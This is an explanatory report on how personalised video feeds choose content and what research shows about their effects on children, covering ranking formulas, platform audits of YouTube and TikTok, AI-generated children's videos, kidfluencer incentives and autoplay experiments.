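# How personalised content recommendation affects children's attention and development

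## What is a personalised feed, and how does it choose what a child sees next?

A personalised feed is a stream of videos or posts that software, called a recommendation system, chooses for one user. The system uses that user's past behaviour to predict how they will respond to each item, then selects and orders content based on those predictions. TikTok's For You page, the YouTube home page, Instagram Reels and the rows of titles on Netflix all work this way. Many of these systems are designed to increase engagement, the industry's word for measured responses such as watching, finishing, liking, sharing and coming back.

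Parents and regulators worry about what personalised feeds do to children's attention, tastes and emotional development. This worry combines two separate questions, whether heavy users fare worse than other children and whether personalised recommendation is the reason. Other features of heavy use could also explain a difference. On TikTok, for example, heavy users also get an endless supply of very short videos and may give up sleep or homework to watch them.

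### From millions of videos to the next one

Companies keep many details of their feeds private. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together the process from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and finds that the big services follow much the same sequence of steps.

A personalised feed starts with a record of what the user does. TikTok says this includes the videos a user has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, and their region and language settings. TikTok's one-page user guide, *Control your scroll*, adds how long someone watched and what they searched for. Users like videos and search deliberately, but they generate watch time just by watching, so even a four-year-old who cannot type a search produces plenty of it. The law limits what companies may collect from children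 under 13 without consent, but Children and Screens' *What Data Do Platforms Collect?* warns that platforms are known to break those limits.

Next the system cuts down the catalogue. Moderation filters remove forbidden material, usually once for all users. A fast, rough model then selects the items this user might want, typically about 500 by Thorburn and colleagues' estimate, out of possibly millions. Some of these candidates come from other people's behaviour. If a child has watched two videos, and another user watched the same two and then a third, the third becomes a candidate for the child.

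A slower and more accurate model examines the survivors. For each one it estimates the probability of several responses: that the child will finish it, replay it, like it, swipe it away. The system then combines those estimates into a single score. In its general form:

score = w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(replay) + w₃ × P(like) − w₄ × P(skip) + other terms

P(finish) is the predicted probability that this child will finish this video, and each w is a weight that reflects how much the company values that response. Responses that signal dislike get a minus sign. The "other terms" include, for example, a penalty for low-quality material. Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform ranks on engagement alone. They also report that YouTube's ranking favours watch time, while TikTok's favours retention and time spent in the app.

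The system sorts the items by score, then adjusts the list for variety. TikTok, for instance, replaces a video that is too similar to those around it, such as one with the same soundtrack. TikTok also has fixed rules, including one that keeps videos by creators under 16 out of the For You feed. The child then sees the top of the list, and the system adds the child's response to its record.

### A worked example

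Suppose a ten-year-old opens a short-video app and the system has three videos left to choose from. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the company has set the weights at 1 for finishing a video, 2 for replaying it, 3 for liking it and −1 for skipping it.

| Clip | P(finish) | P(replay) | P(like) | P(skip) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football trick | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
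| Baking | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Marble run | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The sum for football is 0.50 + (2 × 0.05) + (3 × 0.06) − 0.30 = 0.48, so football comes first. The child swipes it away after a second, watches some of the baking clip, and then lets the marble run play through twice without touching the screen. With these three new observations, the system makes new predictions for the next clip of each kind.

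| Next clip | P(finish) | P(replay) | P(like) | P(skip) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble run | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Baking | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Football trick | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The item that was ranked last is now first because the predictions changed. The child pressed nothing, and the company kept the same weights. The software also cannot determine for certain why the clip ran twice. The child may have been delighted by it, been puzzled by it, or left the phone playing on the sofa.

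Real feeds do shift towards what a user searches for and watches. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) set up TikTok accounts that searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results and then watched every cooking clip that came up. Cooking made up 44.5% of these accounts' next 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

Anything without a term in the formula has no direct influence on the order of the feed. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recommendation methods on a public set of about 150,000 short videos, which a language model had graded for how far each one explains or reasons about its subject. The methods predicted engagement well, but their picks were only marginally better on depth than a random draw. The grading relied on captions and transcripts, so it will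 have missed depth in the pictures, but the result is what one would expect from a formula with no term for depth. A company could add a term for educational value or for suitability at a given age. In UNICEF's *How social media keeps children’s attention*, the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi says that using an algorithm is not a problem in itself, and that much depends on what its designers tell it to maximise.

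### What large AI models have changed

Since 2025 several companies have rebuilt parts of this sequence around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. YouTube uses its version for both long videos and Shorts, and *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The older model gave each video an arbitrary ID number and learned about it mostly from who had watched it, so it had little data on videos with few viewers. The new one replaces the ID with a short code based on the video's content, such as its images, sound and text. Videos that resemble each other, or that people often watch together, get similar codes. A version of Google's Gemini model, retrained on viewing records, then uses a person's history (roughly the last 100 watches, in one set of tests) to generate the codes of videos that person is likely to watch next.

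The new model's clearest gain was in the range of videos it showed. He et al. counted the different videos that made up 95% of what each model showed, and on Shorts the new model's count was 13 times larger. This makes it easier to serve a child with an obscure interest. Total viewing changed much less. When the engineers added the new model's suggestions to the live service, the click-through rate on Shorts panels rose by 4.96% and views by 0.39%, compared with giving the old model more room. YouTube trains the new model on about 250 million examples a day, so it also adapts quickly to its users.

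Netflix has tested a similar system, described in *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), that turns each member's history into ordinary text and has a language model use it to rank the whole catalogue. In a large live test, it outperformed the company's existing ranker, which depends on thousands of hand-made inputs, while using far fewer of them. The stated aim is long-term satisfaction, measured partly by continued membership, rather than short-term engagement alone. In principle, engineers can also steer such a model with written instructions, whereas the older design needed a new model for each new purpose.

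The scoring rule has stayed the same even as the models behind it have changed. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its feed in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* traces the new ranker to Grok-1, a language model from X's sister company xAI. The documentation in xAI's *x algorithm* still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. People still choose the weights, though better models make the predictions more accurate.

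### Three parts of a feed

When researchers compare children who use TikTok with children who don't, they are comparing at least three things at once.

A feed can have three separate features. The first is personal selection, which this section has described so far. The second is endless supply, where autoplay and infinite scroll bring up the next item without the viewer really deciding to watch it, and the feed has no natural end. The third is speed, meaning how short the items are and how often the subject changes. A service can have any of these without the others. For example, a feed that showed every child the same random clips would be endless and fast but not personalised. A list of three films chosen for one child would be personal, slow and finite.

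*Children's Online Experiences* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, includes interviews with children who had stayed online longer than they meant to, and with their parents. They gave infinite scroll, autoplay and streaks (counters that reward daily use) as examples of features that kept the children online. All three would work just as well on a feed with no personalisation.

| Service | Personal selection | Endless supply | Speed |
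|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Drives the main feed; skips and watch time both count | No end to the feed; one swipe brings the next clip | Seconds to a few minutes per clip |
| YouTube | Drives the home page, "next video" and Shorts; searches and subscriptions also matter | Autoplay on long videos, infinite scroll on Shorts | Slow on long videos, fast on Shorts |
| YouTube Kids | Works within a filtered catalogue; a parent can limit the app to approved videos | Autoplay, which a parent can switch off | Mostly videos of several minutes |
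| Subscription streaming (Netflix, Disney+) | Orders rows of titles within a bought-in or commissioned catalogue | The next episode starts by itself, but a series runs out | Episodes and films, from about ten minutes to two hours |

TikTok has the strongest form of all three, so it is the hardest service to use for working out which part matters. Common Sense Media's *Recommended content in TikTok* (2024) describes a continuous stream in which users come across new topics without searching for them. YouTube is two services for this purpose, and a study whose questions mention only "YouTube" doesn't separate them.

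Shorter videos also give the system more responses to learn from when it chooses what to show next. An hour of 20-second clips produces 180 responses, while an hour of 25-minute episodes produces two or three. Netflix can be selective about the evidence it uses, and Li and colleagues leave very short plays out of the viewing history because they add little. On a short-video feed, however, quick swipes are some of the most plentiful evidence available.

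### How many children use them, and for how long

The best recent measurements come from a British study, Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), which used software to track the phones, tablets or computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. The children spent an average of 3 hours 36 minutes a day online, and 93% opened YouTube at least once. The last row of this table, for ages 15 to 17, comes from a separate Ofcom panel from May 2025, so it is not strictly comparable with the rest.

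| Age | All online use per day | YouTube | TikTok | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 2 h 53 min | 1 h 8 min | 6 min | 9 min |
| 10–12 | 3 h 34 min | 46 min | 16 min | 34 min |
| 13–14 | 4 h 19 min | 35 min | 27 min | 1 h 13 min |
| 15–17 | 6 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 50 min | 35 min |

Average time on TikTok is lower here than its reputation suggests, partly because the averages include children who never open it. Use also varies so widely that the average describes rather few children. Among 8-to-14-year-olds who use each service, the heaviest quarter spent about 1 hour 6 minutes a day on TikTok and 2 hours 38 minutes on YouTube. Across everything online, the heaviest quarter averaged 6 hours 42 minutes a day and the lightest 51 minutes.

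These figures are probably too low for video. The software could not track television sets, games consoles, Chromebooks or Amazon's Fire tablets, and most families installed it on only one device. Television matters a lot for younger children. Tubefilter (2025) reports an earlier Ofcom survey in which 20% of children aged 4 to 15 went to YouTube first when they turned on the television, with Netflix second. According to VideoWeek (2026), 61% of UK households have Netflix and 26% have Disney+.

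Surveys give a different picture because they depend on what children remember and admit to. In late 2025, 67% of British children aged 8 to 17 told Ofcom that they had used YouTube in the past four weeks, and 60% said the same of TikTok. The tracking study counts any visit of more than a second, which goes some way to explain its higher figure for YouTube. Age limits hold back fewer children than one might think. Among 8-to-12-year-olds, 90% said they used at least one service with a minimum age of 13, and 45% said they used TikTok. (YouTube is part of that 90%, and it does allow younger children on accounts that a parent supervises.)

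In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), two-thirds of 8-to-17-year-olds on social media said they mainly read, watch, follow or like, and about a third said they comment, share or post. The same summary reports that smartphone ownership rises from 56% at age ten to 83% at age eleven, when children start secondary school.

The most complete figures for younger children are American. Common Sense Media's *The 2025 Common Sense Census* (2025) found that children aged 8 and under spend about two and a half hours a day with screens. That is roughly the same as in 2020, but they now watch less traditional television and spend more time on short-form video and gaming. Forty per cent have their own tablet by age 2. In *US Teen Digital Habits 2026*, Flores-Marquez forecasts that American teenagers will spend 1 hour 18 minutes a day on TikTok, though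 an analyst's forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement.

### What researchers measure in children

"Attention" covers several things in this literature, and studies that seem to disagree have often measured different ones.

Sustained attention is the ability to stay on one task over time. Psychologists measure it with timed tests. In one common test, a series of letters flashes up over ten minutes or more, and the child presses a key for every letter except X. Missed letters and wrong presses both count as errors. Inattention symptoms are everyday signs such as distractibility and forgetfulness, which a parent or teacher usually rates on a questionnaire. A high rating is not a diagnosis of ADHD. Test scores and ratings do not agree closely, since a child can do well on a quiet laboratory test and still often lose things in daily life.

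Executive function means the mental skills of holding information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between tasks. A child might use these skills to repeat a string of digits backwards, name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in blue, or sort cards by shape after getting used to sorting them by colour.

Socio-emotional development is how a child learns to manage feelings, form a sense of self and get on with others. No single test measures all of this, so researchers use questionnaires about mood, self-esteem, behaviour and friendships, or watch young children at play.

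Problematic use is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with daily life. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, and it is distinct from long hours of use. It also overlaps with some of the outcomes. A child who struggles to resist impulses will tend to score high on it almost by definition, so a link between problematic use and weak self-control is less informative than it appears. Preference change is a change in what a person likes, not in what they are shown. In the invented example, the ranking changed within three clips, but the child's tastes may not have changed at all.

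### What each kind of study can establish

A cross-sectional study measures everyone once. Researchers might ask 2,000 twelve-year-olds about their TikTok use and have their teachers rate their attention. If the heavy users get worse ratings, there are at least three possible explanations: TikTok harmed their attention, children with poor attention are drawn to TikTok, or something else, such as bad sleep or trouble at home, leads to both. Researchers can adjust for the factors they measured, but they cannot tell from this kind of study which explanation is right. When the same parent reports a child's screen time and behaviour, exasperation may also lead the parent to exaggerate both.

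Longitudinal studies follow the same children over time, so they can establish whether the use or the trouble came first. The better ones test whether a child who used a service more than usual one year had more trouble than usual the next. Comparing children with themselves rules out stable differences between families as an explanation, but not things that change during the study, such as a new school or a depression that shortens concentration and increases scrolling in the same month.

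In a randomised study, researchers assign participants to groups by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference is good evidence that whatever the researchers changed caused it. If they cut one group's use of TikTok, they changed personal selection, endless supply and speed together, and also gave those children more free time. To test personalisation itself, a study must switch it off and leave everything else the same. Such experiments tend to last days or weeks, a short time compared with childhood.

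The size of a result matters as much as its statistical significance, because a large enough sample will make even a trivial difference significant. One common measure of size is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so r = 0.10 corresponds to 1% and r = 0.30 to 9%. By convention, researchers call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

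The other measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve and heavy users do worse by d = 0.2, the average heavy user scores below about 58% of the other children, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The two groups overlap almost entirely, so a test score can't reliably identify a heavy user.

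A small average effect can still matter across a population. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 children have attention problems bad enough to need help, and that some influence worsens every child's score by d = 0.1. If scores follow a bell curve, the number needing help rises by 11 to about 61, even though most parents would not notice the change in their own child. This estimate holds only if the influence causes the shift and affects all children equally.

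## What do recommendation systems show to children?

Researchers outside the companies study what recommendation systems show children mainly through audits. They use a service as a child might, often through an account that gives a child's age, and record what it recommends. In many audits, a program called a sock puppet simulates the user's watching and clicking. This lets researchers check whether a service recommends harmful content without showing it to a real child.

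An audit can describe a set of recommendations quite well, but it is harder to tell whether the recommendation system is responsible for them, because the system can only choose from what people upload. Nearly every study has this problem.

### Loud thumbnails and a missing rabbit hole

*Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children* (Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed description of what YouTube recommends to primary-school children, but its data are now rather old, dating from January 2022. The researchers chose 12 search terms popular with children of about 6 to 11, such as Minecraft, Roblox, MrBeast and "try not to laugh". For each term, they opened the first result that was not an advert. When the video ended, they took a screenshot of the 12 videos YouTube recommended next, then clicked one at random. Twenty rounds for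 each term gave 2,880 thumbnails, the small still images that advertise videos.

Trained students then rated six features of each thumbnail as absent, mild or clear, without knowing which search or round the thumbnail came from.

| Feature | Mild or clear | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue (shocked faces, confrontations, puzzling images) | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Visual loudness (saturated colours, clutter, capital letters) | 79.1% | 32.2% |
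| Lavish excess (piles of money, cars, sweets or toys) | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| Creepy or bizarre images | 44.6% | 15.3% |
| Violence, peril or pranks | 40.6% | 9.7% |
| Gender stereotypes, including sexualised bodies | 18.2% | 4.8% |

The violence category includes gore and weapons, but also pranks and lava, which is an ordinary hazard in Minecraft. About 41% of thumbnails had at least a hint of something in the category, but fewer than one in ten showed it clearly. Some of the creepy images were nasty by any standard, such as a stuffed animal hanging from a noose.

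Radesky and colleagues did not find the "rabbit hole" they expected, in which each round of recommendations would be a little worse than the last. Over the 20 rounds, visual loudness rose slightly, gender stereotypes became slightly less common, and the other four features showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that the starting level may have been too high to rise much.

Their method may also explain the result. They were logged out, on a new laptop with a new router, so YouTube had almost no history to use. They also clicked at random, whereas a child who always picked the scariest picture would have given the system a pattern to learn. The team considered clicking the most eye-catching thumbnail, but so many qualified that they couldn't write a reliable rule for choosing one. The study is therefore a weak test of how a personalised feed affects a child with strong preferences.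 It also covers only thumbnails, and a tame video can have a lurid thumbnail. There was no comparison group of videos that YouTube had not recommended, so it is unclear whether the system favoured loud thumbnails or whether most gaming and prank videos have them anyway.

Younger children's searches seem to lead to safer videos. Radesky and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Papadamou and colleagues, which started from toddler searches such as Peppa Pig and found a 3.5% chance of encountering an inappropriate video within ten recommendations. This is likely because YouTube can label and filter nursery rhymes as children's content, but treats gaming and comedy videos as general viewing even though eight-year-olds love them.

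### Does a child's account get a safer feed?

The service has a viewer's registered age only when the viewer is logged in, so an account registered to a 13-year-old might get milder videos than an adult's.

For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) set up accounts with ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels. They scrolled through 300 videos on each, watching for about 20 seconds at a time. When they scrolled YouTube without searching for anything, they judged 15% of the videos recommended to the younger group to be harmful, against 8.17% for the older group. The first harmful video reached the younger group after an average of 3 minutes 6 seconds.

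Those percentages are less reliable than they look. Each combination of platform, age and style of use had only one account, and two accounts can differ by chance. "Harmful" was also a broad label. It covered racist rants but also, at the lowest severity, stand-up comedy about politics and parodies of controversial podcasters. YouTube asks a parent to choose a level of restriction when someone under 16 opens an account. The team chose the loosest level, which is realistic for a child whose parents aren't paying attention, but did not test the stricter ones.

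In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) ran ten accounts registered at age 13 and ten at just over 18, all in Italy, for four days, and collected more than 7,000 videos. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to judge from each video's written description whether the video broke TikTok's rules on harmful content. The median share of feed videos it flagged was 2.3% for the youth accounts and 3.4% for the adult accounts. Two of the youth accounts were far above the rest, at about 14% and 25%, which is a good reason to distrust any audit that relies on a single account.

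An account's searches affected how much harmful content it was shown much more than its age group did. When one account from each age group searched for terms related to harm, GPT-4o flagged about 28% of the results for both. TikTok blocked some searches on youth accounts, including "alcohol" in English, but did not block the Italian word "alcol".

Xue and colleagues conclude that TikTok may hardly distinguish between teenagers and adults, but their own manual check makes this less certain. Three Italian speakers watched 100 of the videos, 50 from each age group, half of them from searches. They judged 26 of the adult group's videos and 15 of the youth group's to be harmful. They agreed with GPT-4o on only 59% of the videos it had labelled harmful. Labelling errors like these tend to make a real difference between two groups look smaller, so the youth accounts may have had more protection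 than the automated count suggests.

Together, these audits strongly suggest that entering a child's true age doesn't keep harmful material out of their recommendations. They don't reliably measure how much of it a 13-year-old gets, or show that younger accounts get more.

TikTok has a separate version of its app for children under 13 in the United States. It has no search, comments or messages, and a child can do little except watch, like or report videos. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025), in *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, recorded 1,471 showings of 485 different videos in this version. They counted a video as child-directed if it had, for example, cartoon characters, simple games or young children in it, and 83% of the 485 videos did not qualify. Most of those were harmless, and nature was the most common category among them. The researchers found nine inappropriate videos, or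 about 2% of the 485, including some with sexual content or swearing.

TikTok's mode for under-13s seems to be bland rather than dangerous. The same videos kept coming back, and accounts set to ages 3, 7 and 11 got much the same selection. Figueira and colleagues did not test whether the feed responds to what a child watches. They worry that bored children will lie about their age to get into the ordinary app, which is plausible, though they didn't measure it. The mode isn't available in Britain, so the many under-13s there who use TikTok are on the ordinary app.

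### What the feed leaves out

Parents also care about what a feed leaves out. In Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, many parents fear that YouTube is teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) investigated this using sock puppets on computers inside the country. Each sock puppet first watched ten videos, for up to about five minutes each, to pass as a child or an adult who liked either Kyrgyz or Russian videos. It then took eight steps, choosing a recommendation or returning to the home page, and recorded the top six recommendations at every step. Students in the capital, Bishkek, labelled the languages in all the project's 10,741 videos by hand.

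The simulated adults who had watched Kyrgyz videos kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones, and the simulated children who had watched Russian cartoons kept getting mostly Russian ones. For the simulated children who had watched Kyrgyz cartoons, Kyrgyz videos were the most common only at the start. By the eighth step, videos in English and videos without words were both more common, and the odds that a recommendation was in Kyrgyz had fallen by two-thirds. TikTok accounts that watched cooking clips soon got far more of them, but these simulated children had an equally clear preference and the recommendations moved away from it.

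Two YouTube channels alone held more than 1,300 hours of children's video in Kyrgyz. There is much more in Russian, though, and a system that selects videos based on what other people watch could come to favour the bigger languages without any rule to do so. Escher and colleagues doubt that supply is the explanation, because English, the most common language on YouTube, would then dominate everywhere, and it didn't. They did not identify the mechanism, but they found that when a simulated adult had first watched Kyrgyz videos on the same device, the child got more Kyrgyz recommendations at all eight steps, even after watching Russian cartoons.

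Feeds can also lack depth. Deng and colleagues tested 13 recommendation methods in August 2026 and found that they barely beat a random draw on depth. They graded short videos on a seven-level scale. A level 0 video mainly amuses or impresses, level 2 explains a single idea, level 4 explains how something works, and level 6 builds a general principle. They then converted the grades to a score out of 100. On the full set of videos, a random selection averaged 6.59, and the methods' top 20 picks averaged between 6.70 and 7.59. Level 1, an isolated fact or opinion, corresponds to a score of 16.7, so the typical pick was closer to level 0 than to level 1.

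On the full set, every method scored slightly above random, so the results don't quite support Deng and colleagues' description of this as a preference for shallow videos. It looks more as if the methods reproduced the mix of videos they were given, regardless of depth. That mix came from a week of real viewing by about 10,000 people, so the original app's recommendations had presumably shaped it already. All the scores are also a little too low, because a video without a usable transcript counted as zero. The viewers were not specifically children, and the researchers ran the methods on stored data, not in a live app.

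### AI-generated videos for young children

If a recommendation system does not select for depth, the feed will depend heavily on what is in the catalogue, and AI tools have made it much cheaper to add content. The result is commonly called "AI slop", which Fortune (2026) describes as mass-produced AI video that is cheap to make, often bizarre or nonsensical, and designed to hold attention.

The fullest evidence on young children comes from a February 2026 New York Times investigation, Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. Reporters used a private browser to watch popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel, then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through the Shorts that YouTube recommended. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos over several weeks. Many of the AI-made videos came from channels that claimed to teach toddlers about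 letters and animals, and none of those clips lasted longer than about 30 seconds. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

In one 15-minute session, which followed a CoComelon video, more than 40% of the clips appeared to contain AI-generated pictures. Lajka gives no average for the other sessions, so we can't infer from this figure how much of a typical toddler's feed is AI-made. Identifying AI-generated clips was also partly guesswork. The reporters relied on YouTube's labels, visible mistakes and a software detector, and some AI clips were good enough to fool a casual viewer.

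Still, the investigation shows that a child can start from a well-known nursery-rhyme channel and reach this material just by scrolling. The reporters also found it easily on YouTube Kids, despite the filtered catalogue. Some of it contains errors that matter for a child learning to count or read. In *How the Attention Economy Impacts Young Children*, Radesky relays two examples from the video creator Carla Engelbrecht: a counting song that shows ten forks when the lyrics say "eight", and an alphabet clip in which the voice says "H for Hat" but the caption reads "Hate".

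AI tools tend to produce short vertical clips. Radesky notes that American children aged 8 and under watched an average of 14 minutes of short-form video a day in Common Sense Media's 2025 census, up from one minute in early 2020.

YouTube allows AI-generated videos, but a spokesperson told The New York Times that creators must disclose AI use when a viewer could easily mistake the result for a real person, place or event. The rule doesn't cover cartoons, so most videos of singing animals need no label. Times reporters also found that creators of realistic videos did not always follow the rule. After the reporters sent YouTube five channels as examples, the company barred all five from earning advertising money and from appearing on YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos from YouTube Kids and deleted a clip in which animals changed colour after an injection, though similar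 clips stayed up on the same channel.

Campaigners wanted a general rule instead of case-by-case removals. In April 2026 the children's advocacy group Fairplay organised an open letter to the heads of YouTube and Google. According to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026), the signatories included child psychiatrists, educators and 135 organisations, among them the American Federation of Teachers. Radesky wants YouTube to label AI videos clearly, stop recommending and paying for them, and let viewers turn them off.

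YouTube has taken some steps against low-quality AI-generated videos, or "slop". *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June it had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to flag slop. Some people who make videos themselves but never show their faces complained that the crackdown had affected them too. *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) reports that YouTube still allowed AI videos in August if they followed certain rules, though it would not pay some of their makers. In November, viewers still could not block AI videos. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) suggests workarounds such as limiting time on Shorts or paying for a subscription that removes AI-generated adverts, but neither removes AI videos from the recommendations.

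### How creators adapt

Creators earn more when more people watch, so they have good reason to study what gets watched. Some services let a creator publish two thumbnails for the same video and keep the one that brings more engagement. If thumbnails with shocked faces do better, creators will probably keep using them, and eventually even a feed that chose videos at random would be full of them.

Wei, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, measured what brings views on channels built around "kidfluencers", children whose families film them for an audience. They used software, including a language model, to check the titles, thumbnails and descriptions of 4,208 videos from 56 YouTube channels for six features. Because some channels are more popular than others, they compared each video with others from the same channel.

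| Feature of the video | Difference in views |
|---|---|
| Emotional bait, such as exaggerated shock or crying | +65.6% |
| Staged performance | +56.0% |
| Private or vulnerable moments | +40.3% |
| Manufactured conflict | +39.7% |
| Challenges and competitions | +20.9% (could be chance) |
| Product placement | −3.8% (could be chance) |

Older videos have had longer to collect views, so the researchers also compared videos that the same channel published in the same year. Those that scored high for the features overall still had 44.4% more views. The result for product placement is the least reliable in the table, because in a check of 53 videos, human raters disagreed with about a third of the software's "commercial" labels.

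Videos of children crying or shrieking may draw views because children like watching other children do this, because YouTube's system promotes such videos more, or both. Families may also put more work into the videos they stage. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate audience taste from the algorithm's influence. The difference hardly matters, though, to a family deciding what to film next.

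Both large businesses and individuals make videos for children. Wei and colleagues describe a family network with 13 channels, more than 300 million subscribers and a production team of 50, whose policy is to use saturated colours and children's exaggerated expressions on its thumbnails. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, told The New York Times that making AI videos for children had become a full-time job. Hassan defended this work by pointing out that children's television has relied on eye-catching effects for years. However, someone at a television channel decides what to broadcast, whereas most YouTube videos reach children without anyone checking them first.

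### What an audit cannot show

Sock puppets follow instructions rather than reacting to videos as children do. Eltaher and colleagues' accounts watched nearly every video for 20 seconds, whatever it showed, while a real 13-year-old would have skipped some and replayed others. Feeds respond to skipping and replaying, so real children's feeds could be much better or much worse than the audited ones. Real children's viewing is also messier. In the Kyrgyz families that Escher's team had visited before the audit, children typed searches together, toddlers chose videos by pointing at thumbnails, and several people often shared one phone or television. To find out what children really see, researchers need real children's viewing histories and permission to look at them.

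Adult researchers rated the videos, and Eltaher and colleagues point out that teenagers may judge tone and severity differently. They also note that some teenagers are more vulnerable than others to the same clip.

An audit also records only what appears on screen, so it doesn't measure a child's attention, mood or language. The Kyrgyz project came closest to linking what children were shown to how it affected them, because the earlier visits had covered 15 families over about eight months. Of the 74 YouTube videos that the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian, and the children sang and quoted from them afterwards. Many parents blamed YouTube for their children's preference for Russian. But Russian is also widely spoken in Bishkek, adults there see it as the way to get a good job, and some of the parents spoke it to their children at home.

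## By what routes could a feed affect a child's attention?

There are four main theories of how a feed could affect a child's attention. An endless feed may keep a child watching longer than they meant to. Fast clips that keep changing the subject may make it harder to concentrate on whatever the child does next. Swiping in the hope of a really good clip may become a habit that interrupts other activities. Time on a feed also leaves less time for sleeping, playing, reading and talking to people.

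| Route | Proposed chain of events | Would it work without personal selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost stopping points | The next video starts before the child decides anything, so the child watches for longer | Yes, with any autoplay or endless list |
| Speed and switching | Rapid changes tire or scatter the child's attention, so the next task suffers | Yes, with any fast or choppy video |
| Unpredictable reward | Occasional great clips teach the child to keep swiping | Partly, since random clips also vary in quality |
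| Displacement | Watching takes time from sleep, play, reading and talk | Yes, with anything that takes up time |

Personal selection could still strengthen all four, because a child will probably spend longer on clips that suit them.

An effect on attention could also be either temporary or lasting. A child might be distracted for ten minutes after watching and then be fine, or the ability to concentrate, which develops throughout childhood, might develop more slowly. The experiments below can at best detect a temporary effect. Most of them tested people within minutes of watching, and the ones that used real short-video feeds tested adults.

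### Lost stopping points

Autoplay removes the pause at the end of a programme when a child could decide whether to watch another. This could affect attention by increasing the child's exposure to the feed's other effects, and by giving the child less practice at stopping one activity and starting another, a skill that is part of executive function.

The most relevant experiment with children used Coco's Videos, a tablet app that researchers built for the study and presented in 2018. According to Meevee's *Can giving children more control reduce screen-time battles?*, 24 families with children aged three to five used it at home over three weeks. Before watching, each child chose how long to watch and what to do afterwards, such as reading a book or playing outside. The families rotated through three versions of the app, which differed in what happened when the time was up. In one, the app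 reminded the child of the plan and let them stop watching or start a new playlist. In another, it locked for three minutes. In the third, it automatically played related videos.

Alexis Hiniker, one of the researchers, describes the results in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*. When the playlist ended, children regularly put the tablet away themselves and told their parents what they were going to do next, even though they knew they could watch more. With autoplay, they watched more videos, were less likely to turn the tablet off, and more often needed a parent to step in. Parents found this frustrating, according to a University of Washington press release.

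Hiniker says that the content and the options were the same with and without autoplay, so a better choice of videos can't explain the difference. Every family also tried every version, so differences between the children in each group can't explain it either. This makes the result fairly convincing for a study of 24 families. However, these children had made a plan first, which few children do before opening YouTube, and a pause may help less when there is no plan to return to. The results cover how viewing sessions ended, but not how well the children concentrated afterwards.

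*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured how autoplay affects viewing time, though only in adults. The researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix viewers in the United States and had a randomly chosen half turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They then compared Netflix's viewing records for this period with those from the previous six months. Relative to the group that kept autoplay on, people without it watched 21 fewer minutes a day, a large difference given that these viewers had previously watched about 50 minutes a day. Their sessions were also 17.6 minutes shorter, while the average gap between episodes grew by only 24 seconds.

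Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, so the daily figure reflects a smaller increase without autoplay, not a decrease. The result for session length is clearer, since sessions stayed about the same length with autoplay and got shorter without it. The records also show what Netflix played, which may be more than people watched. Some participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay can keep a series running after they do, so nobody may have been watching for some of the 21 minutes.

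Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. One of them said that having to pick up the remote made them notice they were on their third episode. The group usually spent about 86% of their viewing time on series, where the next item is normally the next episode, so autoplay can lengthen viewing even without personalised recommendation.

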